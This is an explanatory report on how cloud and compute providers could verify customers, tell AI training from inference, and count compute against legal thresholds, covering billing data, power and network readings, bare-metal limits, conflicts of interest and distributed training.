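# Compute providers as classifiers and monitors of AI workloads

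## What does it mean for a compute provider to classify and monitor AI workloads?

A compute provider is a company that owns or operates clusters of AI chips and makes them available to customers or to its own AI teams. The largest are cloud companies known as hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Since 2023, AI policy researchers have proposed that compute providers check what kind of AI work runs on their machines, roughly as banks check large transactions, because governments otherwise depend on what AI developers report about themselves. The provider would use information it already has or could easily collect, such as bills, power draw and network traffic, without reading the customer's code or data.

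Suppose a customer reserves 32,768 AI chips for three months and declares that it will use them to serve a chatbot. Orders of this size are realistic. Oracle's *Deploy a Bare Metal GPU Cluster for AI Workloads* describes clusters of up to 4,096 servers with eight chips each, or 32,768 chips in total, and Oracle's *GPU Instances* advertises clusters of more than 100,000. A popular chatbot might need that much hardware, but so might training a new large model, and in some jurisdictions training at that scale brings legal duties that running a chatbot does not. The provider does not ordinarily inspect the contents of the job, but it can identify the customer, count the hours the customer had the chips, and compare the power and network readings with those of a real chatbot.

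### The machines and who controls them

An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large grids of numbers. A node is one server, usually with several accelerators, and a cluster is many nodes linked by a fast network so they can work on one job. The standard unit is getting larger, and Lambda, which rents out GPU clusters, now treats a whole rack as the unit of AI compute. A workload is a computing job, meaning particular software run on particular hardware for some time.

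Most AI developers rent their clusters as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Under the US government's definition, in NIST's *Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS)*, the customer can run arbitrary software and controls the operating system, while the provider controls the underlying infrastructure. This makes workloads difficult to classify, because an IaaS provider doesn't automatically know what its customers are running, whereas a company that sells access to a finished chatbot knows which model is answering.

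How much a provider can observe depends on whether it rents out a virtual server or a bare-metal one. On a virtual server, the provider runs a layer of software called a hypervisor between the customer and the physical machine. The hypervisor divides up the hardware and keeps customers apart, and it can also let the provider take readings from inside the node. A bare-metal server has no such layer, so the customer gets the whole machine and controls all the software on it. Oracle's *Cloud Compute FAQ* states that no Oracle software runs on its bare-metal servers. Denvr's *Differences of bare metal and virtual machines* states that the company has limited observability into bare-metal hosts and no mechanism to access them, even for support.

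The provider can still measure a good deal. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that it controls the network even when the customer has a bare-metal server. Lambda also reserves two components of each such server for itself. One is a management controller, which monitors the hardware's health and controls how the machine starts up, and the other is a network processor that the customer's software cannot tamper with. Oracle's GPU clusters, as it describes them, have a front-end network that leads to storage and the internet and a separate back-end network that connects the nodes to each other. The chatbot in the customer's order would have to send its answers out through the front-end network. If almost no traffic crosses that network for weeks while the back-end network is busy, the provider has reason to ask questions.

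Bare metal is an important case because large customers seem to want it. Lambda reports that its largest customers have chosen it, and lists frontier AI labs among those who want direct control of the hardware.

### Training, fine-tuning and inference

The model behind a chatbot is a long list of numbers, called weights, together with the rules for combining them with an input. Training means building the model from data. The software runs a piece of text through the model, measures how far the prediction was from the real continuation, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights a little. It repeats this many times. The backward step takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*), so training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per word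 of text as running the model. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators share the work for weeks or months and must keep exchanging results, so they need a fast network.

Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model, usually with much less data and far less compute than the original training. Inference means running a model to get outputs, which takes only the forward step and leaves the weights unchanged. One chatbot answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but AI companies produce so many answers that inference uses most of the world's AI compute, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The provider in the example therefore cannot tell what an order is for from its size alone. It can still use the details of the order to estimate how likely training is. Heim and colleagues consider large-scale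 training much more likely when a customer asks for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network than when it asks for less.

### Four checks

Heim and colleagues distinguish four things a provider might check, which discussions of monitoring often conflate. The table applies their scheme to the chatbot order.

| Check | Question about the order | What the provider would use | Feasibility in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues |
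|---|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | Who is the customer, and who owns it? | Company records, payment details, places of access | Likely feasible, with a rigorous process |
| Workload classification | Are the chips serving a model or training one? | Hardware ordered, power draw, network traffic, chip activity | Likely feasible for large-scale training and inference |
| Compute accounting | How much arithmetic has the customer used? | Chip-hours billed, readings from the hardware | Feasible |
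| Detailed workload verification | Which model, which data, which safety tests? | The code and data, or proofs about them | Not possible without seeing code or data |

A customer can pass one check and fail another. For example, a company whose ownership records are in order may still train a model on machines it reserved for running a chatbot.

A provider can do compute accounting without knowing what a job was, because the total compute a customer could have used is an upper limit on any single job. Regulators count training compute in FLOP, which are floating-point operations such as multiplications. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Heim and colleagues estimate that a developer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 34% utilisation (the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a job achieves).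 On the same assumptions, 32,768 H100s would reach a little over 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is well above the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act and about half the 10²⁶ threshold in a US executive order that the government revoked in January 2025. Better utilisation or newer chips would raise the total. Both thresholds apply to training, so a customer who used the chips to answer users for those 90 days would trigger neither. The provider therefore has to know the kind of job before it can tell whether a threshold applies.

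Detailed workload verification would reveal much more, including what data a model was trained on and whether its developer had tested it. Heim and colleagues reject the simplest method, which is to let providers read customers' code and data. They see some promise in confidential computing, which runs a job in a protected hardware area that the provider cannot look into. Such hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement about what is running on it. A customer could use one to prove a single fact, such as that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. In 2024 nobody had fully validated these techniques in production.

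Classifying and monitoring workloads, in the sense that matters here, means determining the kind of job and counting its compute. Identity checks and customer declarations (a customer's own statements of what it will use the hardware for) come into it because they give the provider something to compare its readings with. Heim and colleagues sketch how this might go:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it sells that could efficiently train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The list may be short.
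2. It runs or simulates known jobs on each configuration and records the readings.
3. From these it sets technical thresholds, or trains a classifier, to tell the kinds of job apart.
4. When a customer asks for one of the listed configurations, the provider verifies its identity, takes its declaration, and tests the declaration against the readings once the job is running. It follows up where the classifier is unsure.

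### From chip inspectors to cloud companies

The earliest detailed scheme gave cloud companies no special role. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for governments to verify rules on large training runs, including rules agreed between rival states, with nuclear inspections as the precedent. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights in the chip's memory, and the chip's owner would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and check that the transcripts account for the saved weights, while chip-producing countries would track sales so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. The design is meant to withstand state hackers, and it could verify both the data and the amount of compute used to train a model. However, it requires new firmware,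 inspectors and solutions to some open technical problems, and Shavit acknowledges that many of the chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) responds to a gap in US export controls, which stopped Chinese firms from buying the best AI chips but not from renting them through the cloud. It proposes that compute providers adopt the know-your-customer (KYC) checks used in banking, which establish who a customer is and who ultimately owns or controls it. The checks would apply only to very large users, whom providers can already identify because they bill by the chip-hour. Providers would also record what each customer wants the compute for and look for usage that doesn't fit, such as a pattern that suggests training when the customer had said deployment.

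Egan and Heim admitted that such statements are hard to verify, since training and inference can both use enormous amounts of compute. They suggested starting with the type of cluster, how the chips are networked, and the chip-hours used. Most later work on workload classification is an attempt to improve on these indicators. Egan and Heim also drew a warning from banking. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split their payments to stay below that amount, a practice called structuring. The equivalent for compute is splitting one large job across accounts or providers so that no part reaches a compute threshold.

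Sastry and colleagues argued for governing AI through its hardware because hardware is easier to detect, withhold and count than data or algorithms. They listed reporting by cloud providers and privacy-preserving workload monitoring among the options, without endorsing either. They warned that a crude version of monitoring could be disastrous for privacy, and they wanted small-scale users excluded from it.

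### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

Heim and colleagues combine these ideas and give the provider four roles. As a securer, it protects models and data from theft and sabotage. Providers already do much of this. Heim and colleagues consider the usual protection adequate against opportunistic thieves but not against well-resourced experts such as state-backed hackers.

As a record keeper, the provider stores information about who used which machines and for how long, which takes no analysis. A government can use these records to follow trends in AI development, and investigators can use them to trace a harmful system to its developer.

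A verifier also has to test whether what the customer said is true. Workload classification and compute accounting are part of this role. In the chatbot example, a verifier would have examined the network readings in the first week, whereas a record keeper would only have kept three months of them on file.

A compute provider acts as an enforcer when it restricts or cuts off a customer's access. This is technically easy, since providers suspend accounts all the time, but Heim and colleagues treat it as separate from verification. One provider might find a mismatch and only refer it to a regulator, while another might suspend a customer because of police information that its own monitoring could not have revealed. They also treat reporting to governments as a separate matter for the law to settle. In many cases, they would have the provider keep its records to itself until a legal authority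 asks for them.

All this assumes that the provider and the customer are different companies, but at the top of the industry they are often the same. Google, for example, trains its models in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to cover in-house compute, meaning clusters run by the company that develops the models, so that a company could not avoid them by saying it has no customer. They recognise that the compute and development sides of such a company both gain from fast progress and have a reason to misreport together. To address this, they suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections, so the government would still have to inspect the largest developers itself.

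The executive order that Heim and colleagues used as their case study is no longer in force, but work on the technical proposal has continued. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms by readiness and put providers' billing records in the top class, usable now. Workload classification got the same rating only where customers cooperate, because nobody had systematically tested it against customers who deliberately disguise their workloads. KYC was rated "near-term" because one provider can do it easily enough, but a customer it turns away can go to several others.

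Two months later Rahman and Tajdari published a test that included disguised jobs, and separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy using nine routine GPU readings. However, the cloud customer in their threat model does not control the server's operating system. Because a bare-metal customer does, the provider would need readings from outside the machine, most obviously power draw. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) got 97% accuracy from power draw alone, on a single chip.

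## Why are the operators of large clusters in a position to do it?

The argument for giving this job to compute providers, which Heim and colleagues set out most fully, rests on five premises:

1. Frontier AI needs very large clusters.
2. Few companies run clusters that large.
3. Those companies control physical access to the chips and can cut a customer off.
4. They already keep useful records.
5. Few of their customers use enough compute to matter.

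If all five premises hold, a government can track the most capable AI systems by dealing with a few companies, each of which typically serves several developers. The premise about records is the least disputed, because a provider can't bill customers without knowing who used which chips and for how long. The other four need more checking, and the facts behind some of them have changed since 2024.

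### How much compute, and who owns it

The need for compute is easiest to see at OpenAI, the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over time. The capacity of the data centres it used grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI converts such figures into the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak speed. By that measure, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly 17 times as many as two years earlier (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

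Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the premise has limits. Some narrow models with dangerous capabilities need little compute, and better algorithms and chips keep lowering the amount needed to reach a given level of capability. Providers are therefore better placed to notice the first developers to reach a new level than those who follow a few years later.

Ownership has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The data don't capture every owner, and peak speed is only a rough guide to what a chip achieves in practice, but the increase supports the view that operators of large clusters are in a position to classify and monitor AI workloads.

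The other 29% includes SpaceX, which trains frontier models, specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and most Chinese owners. A rule that bound only the five largest companies would miss all of them. The company that owns the chips is also not always the one that deals with the customer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents some of its compute from smaller clouds and rents it on to its own customers, so a rule would have to state which company in such a chain does the checking.

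Some frontier developers rent nearly all their compute, and others mostly use their parent company's chips. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute the five developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Main source of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
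| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company, plus some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company |

By the median estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic together account for about 48% of the total. The remaining 52% went to labs inside companies that own large clusters. The ranges are wide, especially for Google and Meta, which don't disclose how they divide their chips between their AI labs and everything else. But the usual picture of a provider checking an outside customer seems to fit only about half of frontier compute.

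Anthropic, at least, has committed to renting for a long time. In November 2026 it amended the securities filing for its stock-market listing to show $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It buys very little outright, having spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $321.4 billion in signed leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

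Not all of that money goes to hyperscalers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also setting up its own data centres under the name Anthropic Direct. Outside partners will find the sites and power, run the buildings and lease the compute to Anthropic, which expects this arrangement to provide a growing share of its compute. A separate company would still be in a position to check workloads, but it might see much less than a cloud company does. A partner that runs the building can read the power meters, but whether it can also read the network traffic depends on who operates the network.

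### Cutting off a customer

Cutting off a frontier developer's access is difficult for commercial reasons, not technical ones. The newsletter article *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion over roughly seven to ten years, even if it leaves the capacity unused. Amazon's share equals about 19% of the order backlog that its cloud business reported in September 2026.

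Anthropic can cancel its contract with Amazon if Amazon commits a material breach and does not fix it. The Microsoft contract also allows cancellation for a breach. A provider that suspended service on its own suspicion, without a law requiring or protecting the decision, might give the customer grounds to leave and could lose many billions of dollars as a result, so it would need to be very sure first. A legal duty to suspend, with protection from liability, would make suspending service much less risky for the provider.

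Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are looser. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either side can end them on 90 days' notice, starting in 2027. The provider can therefore leave without breaching the contract, but the training run in Heim and colleagues' worked example also lasts 90 days, so ordinary notice would be too slow to stop such a run.

It also takes more than one provider to stop a large developer. Anthropic has built software that assigns its work to different types of chip at different cloud companies, partly to depend less on any one of them. OpenAI rents computing power from at least five providers. A single provider could slow either company down, but would see only the work that ran on its own machines.

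### How many customers matter

Heim and colleagues want to limit the checks to customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The number of customers covered depends on where a government sets the threshold.

Few companies work at the very largest scale. The five developers in the table probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to tentative estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to smaller language-model developers, companies running openly available models, recommendation systems, and models for images, biology and robotics. A regulator of frontier AI would have no interest in most of these users, but some of them have a lot of hardware.

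Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, with the five developers accounting for about 6 million. The other 10 million could in theory form about 160 clusters of 60,000, the size needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The number of customers able to train at that scale must be much smaller, since the chips are scattered among many owners and in use for other work. At the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, however, 6,000 H100s would be enough, and a provider might have many customers of that size. The premise that few customers can reach the threshold is sound for the largest training runs, but it weakens each year if the threshold stays fixed while the stock of chips grows.

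Large customers are also easier to find than large training runs. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than the final training of its models. A provider that knows OpenAI is a very large customer therefore knows little about which of its jobs, if any, crosses a threshold.

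### What banks and airlines do

Governments already make private companies check their customers. Heim and colleagues give the example of airlines, which must keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding in specified cases. Banks must also check their customers to prevent money laundering, under standards that governments coordinate internationally. Compute providers, like airlines and banks, are already dealing with the customer when a check is useful. There are far fewer providers able to support frontier AI than there are banks, so supervising them should be cheaper.

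The comparison is weaker on what the company has to find out. An airline needs to know who the passenger is, and a bank can see the amount of every payment. A compute provider can see who the customer is and how many chip-hours they use, but it has to infer the kind of work from indirect signs and may get it wrong.

The balance of power between provider and customer is different too. An airline loses one fare when it turns a passenger away. Few banks have a single customer that accounts for a fifth of their future business, and supervisors would normally treat such dependence as a problem. Supervisors also examine banks' controls and can penalise banks that ignore wrongdoing. Without an equivalent for compute, the bank model would lack the oversight that makes banks enforce their controls.

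### When the provider has reason not to look

The most serious objection to using compute providers as monitors is that some would have to report on their own company. Suppose Google DeepMind trains a model on Google's clusters and the run crosses a legal threshold. The people who would have to report it work for the same company as the people who want to release the model. A report could delay a product and help competitors, and nobody outside the company would know if it was never filed.

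When a company runs its own software on its own machines, its engineers can look up what a job is instead of guessing from power draw and network traffic. But the company might not report this truthfully, and better workload classification does not help with that as long as the company controls both the readings and the report.

Extending providers' duties to in-house compute closes a legal loophole but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Ansari adds that the billing records that make cloud monitoring practical don't cover machines a developer keeps on its own premises. The developer may keep detailed internal records of its clusters, but no paying customer has a reason to check them for errors.

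Close partnerships create a milder version of the same problem. In its filing, Anthropic described its relationship with Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "multifaceted and complex". Forlini explains that all three supply Anthropic with compute, have invested in it, buy its models and compete with it. A partner that reported Anthropic to a regulator could reduce the value of its own investment and lose revenue from reselling Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. SpaceX has rented an entire data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents to Anthropic while training competing models.

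On the other hand, a provider that competes with its customer might monitor it too closely. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers may "gain insight" into its compute needs and use it in their own strategies, and this harm gets worse if monitoring requires them to collect more information. A provider with a small stake in a customer and a strong rival product might also be glad to report that customer. But a regulator could hardly rely on this, since it would not know from outside whether the provider's stake or its rivalry was the stronger motive.

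Because of this objection, a provider's own statement should not be treated as independent verification when the provider is also the developer or has a large financial interest in the developer. The provider's billing and maintenance records can still serve as evidence in a later investigation. Many employees and systems depend on these records, so they are harder to falsify consistently than a single figure in a report to a regulator.

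### Who checks the provider

Heim and colleagues suggest direct government inspections, in which an inspector could compare a provider's reports with its internal records, interview staff and visit unannounced. Inspections would help most with in-house compute, because the evidence would no longer have to pass through the company's own compliance department. They also require skilled inspectors and legal powers. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that neither the EU's AI Act nor the US executive order had developed a robust system of random checks. Two years later, Ansari found that the EU, US and UK approaches still relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to verify them.

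Inspectors could start with electricity use, which utilities already meter for whole facilities. Ansari notes that those readings can reveal large clusters and give a rough estimate of the FLOP they could perform. Without other evidence, the readings can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation, and nobody has published error rates for detecting training this way. They would therefore be more useful for finding undeclared clusters than mislabelled training runs. To catch mislabelled runs, inspectors would need something closer to Shavit's scheme, with samples taken from the chips themselves.

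Licensing would give the government leverage over the provider. Heim and colleagues mention chartering or registration as a way to enforce security rules, and point to US banking, where a firm cannot take federally insured deposits without a charter. A compute licence could make accurate records and access for inspectors a condition of running any cluster above a certain size. Licensing the cluster rather than the sale of cloud services would also cover Google's and Meta's internal use. Regulators would still need a way to detect violations. A threat to withdraw the licence of a hyperscaler whose cloud runs much of the economy would also be hard to believe, so a regulator would probably need smaller penalties, such as fines or limits on new capacity.

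Whistleblower schemes, which Heim and colleagues also suggest, can reveal what people inside the company knew and intended, which inspectors may miss. A very large training run involves researchers, cluster engineers and finance staff, so a company that wanted to hide one would have to trust many people. Such schemes are most useful against deliberate concealment and less useful against careless counting or a generous reading of the rules, which employees may not recognise as a violation. A year without complaints is only weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

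The mildest independence rule would have the monitoring staff report to someone outside the AI business, which helps with everyday pressure but not with a decision by top management. A strict rule might bar a provider from verifying any developer in which it holds a large stake. For Anthropic, that would disqualify Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and leave SpaceX, a direct competitor, as the largest remaining cloud supplier. Hiring an outside auditor with its own access to the readings looks more practical, and would be the only kind of independence available for in-house compute. The auditor would still depend on the company to show it every cluster, so this too works best alongside government inspection.

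### Training without one large cluster

A second, technical objection is that monitoring the biggest clusters may no longer be enough if developers can spread a training run across many distant sites. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training a large AI system required chips in the same physical place.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two developments that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company coordinates a run across several data centres. In decentralised training, many participants contribute hardware over the internet and no central organisation controls the run. Both use the same basic approach, in which each site trains a copy of the model on a different portion of the data and the sites exchange updates to keep the copies in agreement. Newer methods have greatly reduced how much the sites need to communicate.

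Frontier developers already use distributed training. Kryś and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 among the models trained across more than one data centre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The connections would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single campuses where they can get the power, because these are simpler to run.

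The first premise therefore needs rewording: frontier training needs a very large amount of compute, but not necessarily in one place. This makes little difference to the argument if a single provider owns all the sites and adds up each customer's use across them. The 23 sites in Epoch AI's example would also be hard to overlook, since the smallest would have a capacity of 300 megawatts. Detection is harder if a developer splits a run between providers, because none of them would see the total. Kryś and colleagues think newer training methods make splitting a run this way significantly more feasible, although they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

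Decentralised training is a more basic challenge, since there may be no provider to ask. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. The compute used in these runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for frontier training, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because the supply of chips to decentralised networks is limited. Based on the largest volunteer computing project and the Bitcoin network, it estimates that today's decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and it considers them unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

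Kryś and colleagues also expect hyperscalers to keep their lead. Any technique that makes scattered hardware more useful is available to companies with large clusters too, and they can better afford the expensive memory that advanced chips need.

A decentralised network can cause trouble for a regulator without catching up with the frontier, however, because legal thresholds stay fixed while the frontier advances. The largest active network that Epoch AI found in December 2025 was about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. In 100 days at that speed, it would still perform nearly 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just short of the EU's threshold.

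## What can a provider see, and how does it count the compute used?

The law sets compute thresholds in FLOP, but compute providers bill in chip-hours. To tell whether a customer is near a threshold, a provider has to convert its records into FLOP, and how well it can do this depends on which records it has. Heim and colleagues sorted these records into layers, using six interviews with commercial providers and the privacy policies of large and small ones. The table summarises their 2024 assessment.

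| Layer | Examples | Does the provider already collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? | On a bare-metal server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account records | Names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it | No change |
| Billing records | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible | No change |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between nodes, traffic in and out | Yes | To some extent, at a cost in efficiency | Still available |
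| Node readings | Core use, memory use, operation counts | Some providers do | To some extent, at a cost in efficiency | Difficult to collect |
| Code and data | Software, training settings, training data | No | Unclear | Still not collected |

### The layers of data

Account records include identity documents, bank details, tax numbers, and the places and devices from which users log in. Customers supply much of this information themselves and can fake it. One company may have several accounts, and the records help the provider add up the compute used across them. For customers large enough to train a frontier model, Heim and colleagues suggest enhanced checks like those banks make, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer and its owners.

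Billing records are the most reliable data a provider has, because it creates them itself. It charges for some nodes on demand, by the second or the hour, and reserves others for days or months. No major provider publishes exactly how it allocates and meters its hardware, but each needs an accurate system to get paid. A customer can hardly hide how many chips it had or for how long, even if it lies about what it wants them for.

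Providers can take cluster readings from outside the node, even when the customer controls all the software on it. A working node draws considerably more power than an idle one. However, power doesn't rise in proportion to the arithmetic, and moving data uses power too, so the provider gets a better estimate of the compute used if it first calibrates the readings for the particular chip. Traffic between nodes helps to show which of them are working together, and traffic in and out of the cluster can show whether machines elsewhere are taking part in the same job. A customer could alter some of these patterns, but Heim and colleagues expect that this could make the job much less efficient, which is a serious deterrent when a training run costs tens of millions of dollars. They give no measurements to support this judgement.

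Node readings come closest to a direct count of the compute used. AI accelerators contain performance counters that record, for example, how many instructions the chip has carried out, and some counters distinguish between number formats. The provider may need a tool from the chip's maker to read them, and confidential computing can hide some of the readings. The largest customers, who matter most, tend to prefer bare metal, where the provider has no hypervisor to take readings through, so the most precise readings are often unavailable for them. Heim and colleagues also think a customer could distort the counters at moderate cost, while distorting power draw would have a substantial cost.

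Providers normally look at a customer's code and data only when the customer permits it, when they need to in order to keep a cluster running, or when the law requires it. They don't need to see either to count the compute used.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

The basic formula is:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds

The provider knows from its bills how many chips were used and for how long, and it knows their peak speed from the chip's specifications. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, is uncertain. It is typically between 20% and 60% when training a language model, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. Chips lose time waiting for data to arrive from memory and for earlier calculations to finish.

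For the peak speed of an H100, the European Commission (2025) uses 989 trillion operations a second in its guidelines for general-purpose AI models. The number of H100s that a developer would need to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, at 34% utilisation, then follows in four steps:

1. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds.
2. At 34% of 989 trillion, each chip performs about 336 trillion operations a second.
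3. Over 90 days, each chip performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations.
4. Dividing 10²⁶ by 2.6 × 10²¹ gives about 38,000 chips.

Heim and colleagues give around 60,000 chips for the same total, period and utilisation. They don't state the peak speed they used, but their other numbers imply about 630 trillion operations a second, which is 64% of the Commission's figure. They may have doubled the peak speed of an older chip, Nvidia's A100, which is 312 trillion. That would give about 60,600 chips. Or they may have allowed for broken or idle chips, but the allowance would have to be more than a third of the cluster's time. Both explanations are guesses, as the paper gives neither.

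The 38,000 figure is better because every number behind it is known. A provider that checked only customers with 60,000 H100s or more would miss one with 40,000, which could cross the threshold within 90 days. The chatbot order of 32,768 H100s comes to a little over 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the 60,000 figure is right, but about 8.6 × 10²⁵ at the higher peak speed. A developer could reach the EU's 10²⁵ threshold with about 3,800 H100s instead of 6,000.

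A chip's peak speed also depends on the number format, because chips can work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Erben and colleagues report that peak speed is typically twice as high in 8-bit formats as in the usual 16-bit ones. At the same utilisation, a developer training in 8-bit numbers would need only about 19,000 H100s for the example above. The European Commission counts operations equally in every format, so a provider that assumes 16-bit training may report half the true total. When a chip runs jobs in several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the shortest format, since an overestimate is safer here than an underestimate.

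### Rented capacity and measured use

A provider can base its count on the capacity a customer has rented, which Heim and colleagues call the theoretical compute budget, or on measurements of what the chips did, which they call the empirical compute budget.

The capacity estimate needs only billing data, and the provider can make it as soon as the customer signs the order. Its weakness is that utilisation and number format are assumptions. For the chatbot order, with 32,768 H100s for 90 days, reasonable assumptions give very different totals:

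| Assumption | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 20% utilisation | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 16-bit numbers, 34% utilisation | 8.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 16-bit numbers, 60% utilisation | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 16-bit numbers, 100% utilisation | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit numbers, 100% utilisation | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

All of these totals exceed the EU's threshold, so if the customer were training a single model, the provider would not need a more precise count to know that EU duties could apply. The 10²⁶ threshold is harder to judge, because the order would reach it at 40% utilisation but not at 34%.

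Rented capacity gives an upper bound on the compute used by any single job, since the customer may leave chips idle or divide them between jobs. The bound is guaranteed to hold only if the provider assumes 100% utilisation and the fastest number format the chip supports. An estimate that assumes 34% utilisation gives a likely value, which a well-tuned job could exceed.

A measured estimate uses readings instead of an assumed utilisation rate. With access to the node, the provider can calculate the compute used from each chip's peak speed, how heavily its cores were used, and for how long. Without that access, the provider can estimate activity from power draw and traffic between nodes. Either way, the provider no longer counts idle chips.

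The result is still an upper bound for a single job, because the provider can't know that every operation belonged to it. The total includes tests, failed starts and any other models the customer trained. It also includes repeated work, because training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. The European Commission lets developers leave this repetition out of their figures. A measured total can also be too low if the provider has calibrated its power readings badly, so it should come with an error margin.

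Usage is also harder to measure when jobs share a chip. Erben and colleagues point out that a GPU's ordinary utilisation reading does not separate the processes running on it, so if a customer trains in 16-bit numbers and runs inference in 8-bit numbers on the same chip, the provider gets a single figure for both. They think such sharing is probably rare in frontier training, because it makes memory hard to manage.

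Measuring the speed that chips achieve can greatly change an estimate of the compute used, even for a small model. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 235,000 hours of A100 time for pre-training, the main stage of training, at 21% of peak speed, which comes to 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. A provider that knew only the chip-hours and assumed 34% of peak speed would have estimated 9.0 × 10²² FLOP. Its strict upper bound, at 100%, would have been 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly five times the developers' figure.

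*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could use an imprecise compute total to detect undeclared work. The operator of a data centre would declare all its large jobs, and inspectors would use physically secured chips to check the declarations, for example by reproducing parts of the work. They would then compare the sum of the declared jobs with the total they expected from power meters and other sensors. A large shortfall would suggest that the operator had left something out. The sensors could be fitted to existing clusters, which makes the method attractive for bare metal. However, inspectors would have to predict the best utilisation a given job could achieve on a given cluster and the power it would draw, which the paper lists as an unsolved research problem. If the prediction were 20% too low, undeclared work of about that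 size could go unnoticed.

### Why the rate of use matters

Suppose a customer rents 38,000 H100s for 30 days. At 34% utilisation, the chips perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or 3.3 × 10²⁵ over the 30 days. The provider's total is only a third of the 10²⁶ threshold, but at the same rate the customer would reach the threshold about 90 days after starting.

Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate this rate as well as the total, because it can expose structuring. A provider that hosts only one stage of a training run sees too small a total, but can still notice that the customer is working at the scale of a reportable run. A high rate gives the provider a reason to ask what the customer was doing before and what it plans to do next. It doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since a company with a popular chatbot might need extra capacity for a month.

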